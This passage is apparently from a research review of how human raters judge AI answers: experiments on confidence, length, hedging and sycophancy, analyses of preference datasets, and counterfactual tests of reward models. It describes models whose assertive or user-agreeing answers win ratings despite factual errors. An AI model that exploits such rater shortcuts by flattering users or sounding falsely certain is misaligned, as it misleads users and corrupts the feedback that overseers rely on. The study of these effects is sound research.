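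In a pilot study, people working alone chose the right face 73% of the time when they had a good likeness and 7% when they had a poor one. After talking to a partner, people with a poor likeness chose it 60% of the time. Those with a good likeness did worse than their counterparts working alone, at 66%, apparently because less informed partners sometimes talked them out of the right answer.

The other two experiments used an easier task, in which pairs decided which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The less informed partner agreed with the better informed one on about 85% of trials. In the last experiment, there was no detectable difference between pairs who talked face to face and pairs who sent instant messages from separate rooms. People can therefore pick up on each other's confidence from text alone.

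The clearest sign of confidence was suggesting an answer first. Better-informed partners did this on 73% of trials, and people who did it more often were more persuasive. The correlation was about as strong when they had weak evidence (0.43) as when they had strong evidence (0.40), so partners seem to have deferred to whoever answered first, even when that person knew less.

These results probably overstate how readily a rater would defer to a confident answer. The pairs earned nothing if they disagreed, so a participant who didn't know which shape was right had good reason to go along with a partner. A rater has no such reason, because rejecting a confident answer loses them nothing. Raters comparing two finished answers also can't see which author would have spoken first, so they can judge confidence only from the wording.

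### Confidence when interests conflict

In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (2025), Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman used similar shapes but changed the payoffs so that the better informed partner could profit from misleading the other. In each of 55 pairs, both partners earned 30 points if both wrote down the right shape and 20 if both wrote the wrong one. If only one was right, that person earned 60 and the other earned 0 or 10. Two participants chosen by lottery would receive £1 per point. Nobody learned which answers were correct.

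The researchers recorded the last answer each person spoke and the answer they then wrote down privately. They left out one pair who had agreed to disagree on every trial.

| Evidence the person had | Spoken answer correct | Written answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Weak | 76.6% | 74.1% |

People with strong evidence nearly always knew the right answer, but sometimes said the wrong one aloud and wrote down the right one. People with weak evidence were slightly less accurate in writing than in speech. Some of these people went along with the right answer aloud and then wrote down the wrong one, which Pulford and colleagues attribute to distrust.

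The better informed partner gave the right answer first on 63% of trials, opened with a lie on 6%, and waited for the other person to make a suggestion on 31%. Waiting led to the top payoff on 8% of all trials, and opening with a lie did so on 3%. Pulford and colleagues therefore conclude that people deceived mainly by withholding the answer at first. These people didn't need to pretend to be certain, and those who waited may have been trying to look less sure than they were.

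Waiting was common, but there is little sign that it misled anyone by itself. When the better informed partner waited and then told the truth, the other person wrote down the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 80% when they heard the truth immediately. The figure fell to 26% when the better informed partner waited and then lied, and to 19% when they lied throughout. Most of the harm came from the lies, and waiting was beneficial overall mainly because people did it so often.

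Distrust also led to errors. On 13% of all trials, the better informed partner gave the right answer immediately, but the other person still wrote down the wrong one. Even so, people did better with a possibly dishonest partner than with no partner. Those with weak evidence were right 74% of the time here, compared with 53% for people who judged such shapes alone in the 2018 pilot.

This is only indirect evidence about AI answers that sound too certain. The deceivers knew the right answer, whereas a language model may sound confident when it is mistaken. A rater who suspects this still has the same problem as the less informed partners, because discounting every confident answer would mean rejecting many correct ones.

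### When judges find out that confidence was misplaced

People do adjust if they get evidence about a particular speaker. In *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, Birch, Severson and Baimel describe an experiment by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues in which two witnesses disagreed about who had hit a ball through a window. Both were sure of their accusation and sure the day had been sunny. One was also sure the ball was red, while the other thought it might be blue. Adults at first tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything.

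The experimenters then revealed that the day had been sunny but the ball was white. Both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about the ball, but only one had been hesitant about the ball. Adults now favoured her accusation. Her confidence was better *calibrated*, meaning it was a better guide to when she was right.

Five- and six-year-olds still preferred the witness who had been sure of everything. So did adults in a follow-up experiment who had to do something else that took up their attention. Having the relevant facts may therefore not be enough if a judge is too busy to connect them. (Birch and colleagues found that children preferred a calibrated speaker from about the age of four in a simpler task, where they could see whether a confident person had looked inside a box.)

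A little feedback may be enough to change people's judgments. The adults in Tenney's experiment changed their minds after learning two facts about the witnesses' earlier claims. Pulford and colleagues cite research in which people preferred overconfident financial advisers but could become less persuaded by them after seeing proof of the overconfidence.

Some people distrust high confidence from the start. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People with low scores tended to see a highly confident forecaster as more expert. People with high scores tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence and moderate confidence as a sign of expertise. High scorers no longer showed this pattern when near certainty seemed possible, so they were apparently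 considering whether anyone could be that sure.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. A forecaster could therefore look better by being less confident on average but varying their confidence more. This cue is sensible because a calibrated person should be surer of some claims than of others. But a writer can easily add a few hedges in arbitrary places, and a judge who never checks the claims couldn't tell this from real calibration.

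### Judging without feedback

In *The importance of learning when making inferences* (2008), Rieskamp argues that people choose decision rules mainly by learning from experience which ones succeed. The usual alternative view is that they weigh each rule's expected advantages and disadvantages beforehand. Raters of AI answers seldom get feedback, which matters especially if Rieskamp is right.

People don't always learn the right rule from feedback, though. In Newell and Shanks's first experiment, 16 participants saw the result of each of their 60 practice choices, but only one ended up both rating the cues in the right order and looking them up in that order. The four cues were at least clearly labelled, whereas a rater has to work out which features of an answer matter.

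The developer could supply some of the missing feedback by including some pairs in which the better answer is already known and telling raters afterwards how they did. Tenney's results suggest that this could quickly change how raters treat confidence, at least if they have enough time to think. Such feedback would be harder to give on questions with no agreed answer.

The experiments also suggest that raters differ in how they use the same cue, which average results can hide. Suppose two answers are otherwise equally good, but one has a more confident tone, which half the raters take as a sign of expertise and half as a sign of incompetence. The confident answer wins half of the comparisons, so the labels show no preference for confidence even though every rater used it to decide. If the split is 75 to 25 instead, the confident answer wins 75% of the time, and a reward model that fits these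 labels gives confidence a bonus of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. The raters who distrust confidence make this bonus smaller, but the reward model doesn't learn when their distrust was justified.

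## Experiments on people rating model answers

Length and confidence might affect people differently when they rate an AI answer than when they work with a partner or read an argument. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using two studies with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

### Errors that are easy to see

In Hosking and colleagues' first study, four language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevant material or false statements. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the scores from the marked errors.

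Six kinds of error lowered the score, and the other kinds were very rare. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. Raters can spot a refusal at a glance but may need several minutes to check a false claim. Even the people marking errors agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

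Some of this difference is reasonable, since an answer with one mistake is often more useful than no answer. The regression probably understates how much raters care about facts, because it relied on factual errors that other crowdworkers had noticed, and the second study suggests that those workers missed most factual errors.

The crowdworkers also had trouble judging one quality at a time. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the crowdworkers had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They still marked more factual errors in these answers than in the others. Perhaps they formed a bad impression of the whole answer and then assumed that the details were wrong too.

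### Errors in assertive answers

In the second study, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions were to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 answers to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

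| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' figure | Authors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found the most factual errors in assertive answers, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest there. The crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as the authors did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as often in assertive ones. Misstatements of the prompt followed the same pattern. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

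The authors' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 answers for each instruction, so their figures are uncertain. They also knew what they were testing. The instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, so the comparison needs an estimate of the true error rate.

The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they probably didn't do this much. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, the worker had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

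Another group rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues caution that they can't easily tell cause from effect, because assertive answers may really be better, or raters may see good answers as more assertive. The hidden instructions help a little in separating these explanations, since the experimenters chose the tone. Scores were slightly higher for assertive answers and lowest for cautious ones. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so tone wasn't the only difference. The evidence that assertiveness hides errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises overall scores.

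### Length against accuracy

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, made raters choose between qualities. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited the answers where necessary. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. A total of 377 crowdworkers judged 5,280 comparisons, and 20 "experts" judged a sample of 200. (These experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, but weren't specialists in the topics.)

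The table lists some of the Elo ratings, which work like Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. A gap of 100 points means the higher-rated answer should win about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
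| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major factual errors above short correct ones, by a gap that corresponds to a 58% win rate for the wrong answers. Experts preferred the short correct answers, and their ratings gave the same wrong answers a win rate of about 31%. Crowdworkers also rated answers with major factual errors ten points above answers with bad grammar, which is close to a tie.

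The experts favoured length at least as much as the crowdworkers did, though. They preferred long correct answers to short correct ones by 133 points, compared with 121 for the crowdworkers, and both groups rated a long answer with one minor error above a short correct one. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts penalised serious errors. Their preference for length could be sensible, because a 100-word answer has room for more useful advice, and a minor error might be only an invented name.

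These ratings also don't fit the idea that every rater relied on a single cue. Raters who judged only by length would choose the 100-word answer every time and have no preference among answers of equal length. The crowdworkers chose the long wrong answer over the short correct one only slightly more often than not, and among long answers they rated correct ones highest. A minority may still have judged by length alone, which these averages wouldn't show.

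In Wu and Aji's study, longer answers usually contained more information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept the model's answer the same and varied its explanation. Their 179 participants saw versions worded as unsure, somewhat sure or sure, with a long explanation, a short one or none. Without looking up the answer, they estimated the probability that it was correct.

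Confident wording raised these estimates strongly, and longer explanations raised them too. But the extra length didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the confidence heuristic would predict.

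*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later experiment in which participants answered questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them rely more on the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI gave a wrong answer with an explanation, 17.2% of participants' own answers were correct, a lower share than when it gave a wrong answer without an explanation.

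### From a worker's shortcuts to a trained model

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, traced how individual workers' shortcuts carried over into trained models, though in a different task. They had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded signs of low effort such as spending little time, copying phrases from the passage and entering the correct answer first. These signs were moderately correlated with workers' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses the kind of puzzle that Palmeira and Heath used to study reactions to confident forecasters.

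Models that were given only part of the material, such as the question without the passage, did better on questions written by the workers who used shortcuts most. Malaviya and colleagues then trained models on questions from the third of workers who scored highest on a combined measure of shortcut use. These models answered 83.4% of the other workers' questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. Selecting workers by a single measure also led to lower accuracy for five of the six measures, by 0.6 to 3.5 points.

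This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because the workers wrote questions instead of rating answers. But it suggests that low-effort habits can remain in data that looks acceptable and make a model less accurate elsewhere. Malaviya and colleagues also found almost no link between a worker's shortcuts and the length of the passage or the number of questions the worker had already written. Choosing different workers may therefore help more than giving the same workers easier passages or shorter shifts.

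### Professional raters

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and most of the raters had no special knowledge of the subject. For *JudgmentBench*, the best recent test with professionals, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers compared legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to write at one of three levels of quality. They chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

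The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the worse answers to be longer than the better ones and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. This assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If so, any figure above 50% means that lawyers would usually choose the worse answer when it was longer.

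Yang and colleagues stress that the lawyers' preference for longer answers may not be a bias, because careful legal work often takes more words. Regenerating an answer to make it longer may also have made it better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that expertise removes the effect of length, especially since the lawyers were judging work in their own profession.

Clinicians' choices are harder to interpret. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians asked their own questions and compared two models' answers, yielding 1,571 preferences. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Length had no detectable effect after Wu and colleagues accounted for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, although bold text and lists remained significant predictors. But if a model often wins because it writes long answers,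 this analysis may attribute those wins to the model's general quality. The study didn't vary length experimentally, so it can't establish whether length itself affected the clinicians' choices.

Researchers seem to look more closely at citations than general users do. *SciArena* (2025) reports 20,832 votes by 102 researchers who compared answers to scientific questions after an hour of training. In a model of their votes, the number of citations had a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena, a platform for general users, though the two platforms also differ in their questions. Citations that supported the answer's claims made it more likely to win (0.155), while irrelevant or contradictory ones made it less likely to win (−0.154), so the researchers were apparently judging what the citations contributed and not just counting them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference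 Data* (2026) found no significant effect of length in the SciArena votes.

Expertise can also matter when there are no facts to look up. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers' ratings of empathy agreed poorly with those of trained experts and were usually too high. The crowdworkers may have relied on a simple emotional impression, but the experiment didn't test this.

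### Time and tools for checking

Raters don't necessarily use all the time they have. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study could spend up to 20 minutes on each judgement, but their median time for a comparison was 1.9 minutes. When they scored answers against a detailed checklist instead, they took 4.7 minutes per answer, yet the better answer scored higher only 54% of the time. The checklists may not have covered the differences between the answers, so this isn't a clean test of whether extra time helps.

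Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave crowdworkers the narrower task of using web search to judge whether a single sentence by Google's Gemini model was accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so the errors overlapped, either because some sentences were hard for everyone or because the same cues misled the raters.

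In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time. They had more practice by then, but the later experiments also averaged about 13 ratings an hour, down from 25 in the first round. Either practice or the slower pace could explain the improvement.

Jain and colleagues also tested an AI assistant on 280 sentences for which the AI was unsure of its verdict. Some raters saw only its search results and quotations from web pages. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not detectably reduce it where the verdict was wrong. Other raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Their accuracy was higher still when the AI was right (84% to 86%), but significantly lower than that of unaided raters when it was wrong. They relied too much on the verdict as a new cue, even though unaided people were more accurate than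 the AI on these sentences. Among the more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced accuracy.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people adopted its answer more than half the time.

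A cheaper way to help raters is to ask them about errors directly. In Hosking and colleagues' first study, some crowdworkers marked errors before giving an overall score, and their scores matched the errors more closely than the scores of people who rated only quality. They may partly have been trying to be consistent with what they had just marked. Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to rate accuracy separately, but short answers with major errors still scored 955, almost the same as short correct ones at 963. Asking about accuracy may make raters give more weight to errors, but only to those they notice.

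## Analyses of preference datasets

The experiments described above recorded how people judged answers that researchers had written, altered or selected. The datasets used to train reward models contain many more comparisons, and researchers can check them for the same habits without recruiting new raters. They measure a feature, such as word count, in both answers of each pair and count how often raters preferred the answer with more of it. To study several features at once, they fit a regression that predicts which answer was preferred from the differences in those features.

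### How often the longer answer wins

Singhal and colleagues applied the length rule to the three datasets on which they trained their reward models.

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Pairs | Length rule matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Hired raters comparing two answers to a question | 19,600 | 55.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes from users of the website | 100,000 | 59.6% |
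| RLCD | A language model told to write a better and a worse answer | 40,000 | 63.1% |

Only the WebGPT labels come from hired raters, and the length rule did worst on them. Stack Exchange users vote on answers individually, and the dataset treats the answer with more votes as preferred. The RLCD figure is the highest of the three, but no person produced those labels, so the figure is not evidence about human raters.

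In some datasets, chosen and rejected answers differ even less in length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed data in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%, so length alone couldn't distinguish them.

These percentages measure how often the length rule agrees with the labels, not its validity. Measuring validity requires knowing which answer was really better. Yang and colleagues had a stand-in for this, the level of quality they had requested for each piece of legal work. In their original comparisons, the longer piece came from the higher level in 99.3% of pairs, while the lawyers chose the higher-level piece in 66.9%. By this standard, relying more on length would have made the lawyers more accurate, although someone who saw only the stored labels would find the longer piece winning about 67% of the time and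 might suspect a length bias.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found the opposite when it compared preferences between clinical answers to separate scores of their quality. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. A count of labels would look similar for the legal and clinical answers.

### Hedging and emphatic wording

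In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for explicit statements of confidence or uncertainty in four datasets that had been used to train a public reward model. They classed phrases like "I'm 100% certain" as emphatic and phrases like "I'm not sure, maybe" as hedges.

| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% |
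| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Zhou and colleagues found that emphatic wording was slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones, contrary to their expectation. Hedging was also more common in rejected answers, by a wider margin. In direct comparisons, plain answers beat emphatic ones 9% more often, while hedged answers won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The differences are small, and raters may not be responsible for all of them, since one of the four datasets has synthetic labels.

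This seems to conflict with the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, in which quality scores rose with how assertive an answer sounded. Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests how both results can be true. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". The participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements about as often. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

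People apparently treat an answer as confident unless it contains a hedge. An assertive answer can therefore score well without emphatic phrases, and adding "I'm 100% certain" raises its score by almost nothing. The scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment also fit this explanation. Cautious answers scored lowest, and assertive answers scored only slightly higher than answers written without instructions about tone.

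Raters may be partly right to penalize hedging. A model that hedges may have less information to give, and a rater who wanted an answer has reason to prefer a response that provides one. Zhou and colleagues compared wording without checking which answers were correct, so their counts can't show how often a hedge was appropriate.

### Agreement with the user

An answer can also please a rater by agreeing with what the user believes, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for this in HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the dataset on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and quality of writing. They then used a regression to predict the raters' choices from GPT-4's judgments.

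The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. The average rater was therefore not judging answers by agreement alone.

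GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". This criterion covers flattering a mistaken user, but also recommending a vegetarian restaurant to someone who has said they don't eat meat. The raters in this dataset had also written the user's side of the conversations, so they knew what they wanted from the answer. Some of the effect is therefore probably due to ordinary helpfulness.

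An authoritative tone was another strong predictor, stronger than agreement in some versions of the analysis. Zhou and colleagues found no preference for emphatic phrases in four datasets, including HH-RLHF, but in this analysis GPT-4 judged the tone of the whole answer, which can be authoritative without words like "certainly".

To separate agreement from truth, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They paired an answer that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as possible, they sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that were harder to recognise as false. The result shows that raters can prefer a persuasive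 falsehood when they can't check it. It doesn't show that raters like to hear their own opinions repeated, because these crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves.

### Features found without a preset list

Sharma and colleagues could find only the preferences they had thought to ask about. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoided this limit by having a program find the features before they used the preference labels. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learned to describe each difference using about four features from a set of 32. A language model described each feature in words, based on pairs where the feature was strong, and another model tested that description on 300 pairs. Movva and colleagues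 then used the labels to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when both answers were equally long.

They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
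| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | +12 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

The HH-RLHF result supports the finding on hedging, but the feature combines expressing uncertainty with avoiding the question, so raters may have been objecting to the avoidance. Raters' preference for definite answers also depends on the setting. PRISM encouraged its raters to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. On these subjects, they preferred a neutral tone but also marked down answers that declined to take any position. Reddit's users, whose upvotes serve as labels, favoured answers without hedging.

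These later data are at most suggestive about whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Community Alignment raters favoured optimism and disliked a critical stance, while Reddit users preferred the critical stance. But an answer can be critical and still agree with the user. Movva and colleagues also derived their features from the answers without the prompts, which would make it hard to find a feature that depends on what the user said. That "agrees with the user" doesn't appear in their results is therefore weak evidence that raters don't care about it.

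Movva and colleagues checked the features against 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment in which raters had explained their choices in writing. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. Across datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. For HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%, so they do not capture most of what made those labels predictable.

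Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the labels instead. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes rules that would explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The method then keeps the rules that best help a language model reproduce the original choices. Findeis and colleagues point out that a different set of rules could explain the same labels about as well.

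### What a correlation leaves open

The sustainability result probably doesn't reflect hostility to environmentalism, since about 75% of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes to reduce waste. The raters were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, but a reward model could learn to give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

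The effect of length on preferences is hard to isolate, since longer answers may win because of what they contain. Adding a measure of content to the regression helps only as far as the measure is accurate. If GPT-4 measures the content and misses some of the useful information in long answers, the regression will overestimate the effect of length.

A model also may not use every feature that correlates with the labels it was trained on. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on a different task, judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. In the training data, the word "never" is strongly associated with contradiction. The study removed such features from sentences while keeping the meaning, and checked whether two models' predictions changed. Of ten features that correlated with the labels, one model relied on nine and the other on six, even though both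 had trained on the same data.

### Averages that hide different kinds of rater

If the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons in a dataset, at least three very different groups of raters could have produced that figure.

| Raters | Longer answer wins overall | Each rater's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| All lean slightly towards the longer answer | 60% | About 60% for everyone |
| One in five always picks the longer answer, and the rest ignore length | 60% | 100% for a fifth, about 50% for the rest |
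| Three in five always pick the longer answer, and the rest always pick the shorter | 60% | 100% or 0% |

A simple reward model whose only input is length would learn the same bonus from each group, but the developer's best response differs. Dropping one rater in five would remove the length preference from the second group and do almost nothing for the first. By the same arithmetic, the 55.7% for WebGPT could arise if raters chose by length alone for about 11% of labels and length made no difference to the rest.

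To tell these groups apart, a developer needs to know who gave each label. A modest number of labels per rater is enough to spot the extreme cases, since a rater who ignores length has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the longer answer ten times out of ten. Distinguishing a rate of 60% from 50% takes hundreds of labels. Many datasets don't allow either test, and *BA-DPO* (2026) notes that the data behind earlier corrections for length don't record which annotator gave each label.

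Community Alignment does identify its raters, and Movva and colleagues used this to estimate how much the raters' preferences differ. By far the largest disagreement was over format. Raters on average strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This estimate assumes that preferences follow a bell curve rather than counting raters directly, so the method could miss two sharply separate groups. The analysis used length only as a control, so it doesn't show how much raters differ on length.

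A rater who picks the longer answer 60% of the time might be choosing close to randomly with a slight lean towards length, or might be consistently judging something else that happens to favour the longer answer in 60% of pairs. Showing the rater the same pairs again after a delay would help distinguish these explanations. Someone who chooses the longer answer with a 60% chance each time would repeat their own choice on only 52% of pairs, while someone with a stable criterion would repeat nearly all of their choices.

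A rater with a stable criterion might still be using length or something that comes with it. Yang and colleagues had the same lawyers judge each pair before and after reversing which piece was longer, so differences between raters couldn't explain the change in judgments. But the researchers say their estimate can't separate a length bias from a response to better content.

### Fitting take-the-best to a rater's labels

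Peltola and colleagues offer a more direct way to look for one-cue raters. Their version of take-the-best gives a rater an order in which to check the cues, a preferred direction for each cue and an error rate ε. For any pair, the probability of the rater's label is

- 1 − ε if it agrees with the first cue that separates the answers,
- ε if it disagrees with that cue,
- 1/2 if no cue separates them.

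Multiplying these probabilities over all of a rater's labels shows how well a given order of cues explains them. For example, suppose a rater judges 20 pairs. The longer answer is the more accurate one in ten pairs and the less accurate one in the other ten. The rater picks the longer answer in all of the first ten and in eight of the others. A rule that checks length first then matches 18 labels, and a rule that checks accuracy first matches 12. If each rule gets the error rate that suits it best, the probabilities are

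length first: 0.9^18 × 0.1^2 ≈ 0.0015

accuracy first: 0.6^12 × 0.4^8 ≈ 0.0000014

The length-first rule makes these labels about 1,000 times more probable than the other rule does. All the evidence comes from the ten pairs in which the cues conflict, because both rules predict the same choices in the others. A dataset in which the longer answer is nearly always better, like the lawyers' original comparisons, would provide very little evidence about which rule the raters follow, however large it was.

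A developer could fit this model to each rater separately and count the raters whose choices are consistent with checking length first. But the fit can't show how a rater thinks, since a weighted sum with enough weight on length produces the same choices.

In Peltola and colleagues' simulation, the learner that treated the judge's mistakes as random became more confident but settled mostly on wrong values. The learner that modeled the judge as using take-the-best moved closer to the true values with the same comparisons. This was one small example with a simulated judge, and the researchers left a test on human choices for future work.

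### When inconsistency has a direction

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference and that the resulting errors don't always cancel out. This challenges the usual defence of noisy labels, which is that random errors cancel out. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 cases where one person had rated nearly identical material twice, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

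PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, provides evidence that inconsistent raters shift harm scores in one direction. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have used them to screen these people out beforehand.

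The link between strictness and consistency may be partly arithmetic. A rater who scores almost every prompt above 90 can rarely differ from their own earlier rating by 15 points. If most of the prompts are fairly harmful, that alone would make the stricter raters look more consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of harm rather than length, but careless labels could be systematically biased there too. Suppose raters judge 70% of pairs carefully, and the longer answer wins half of those. If they choose at random for the rest, the longer answer wins 50% overall. If they are tired and pick the longer answer for the rest, it wins 65% overall.

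Checking for consistency wouldn't catch raters who always pick the longer answer. These raters give the same verdict every time, while one who tries to weigh two close answers on their content may change their mind. A developer who removed the most inconsistent raters could therefore increase the share of labels from people who judge by length.

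## Controlled tests of reward models

Counterfactual pairs can show which features a reward model uses. They are easier to use on a reward model than on a person, because a researcher can test thousands of pairs without fatigue or memory of the earlier version affecting the scores. The hard part is changing only one feature.

### How to make a counterfactual pair

The obvious way to test a reward model is to have a language model rewrite an answer with one feature changed and compare the two scores, but this can mislead if the rewrite changes other features too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a film review that was full of typos and scored −7.6. They had GPT-4o rewrite it so that it no longer began with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. But GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone comparing only the scores would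 wrongly conclude that the reward model deducts two points for an opening vowel.

Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o put the opening vowel back, the typos stayed fixed, and the score was still −5.6. The estimate compares the two rewritten versions and ignores the original:

effect of the vowel = score with the vowel restored − score with the vowel removed = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The double-rewrite estimate compares two versions that have both been through GPT-4o, so the effect of its typo fixes cancels out. When Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

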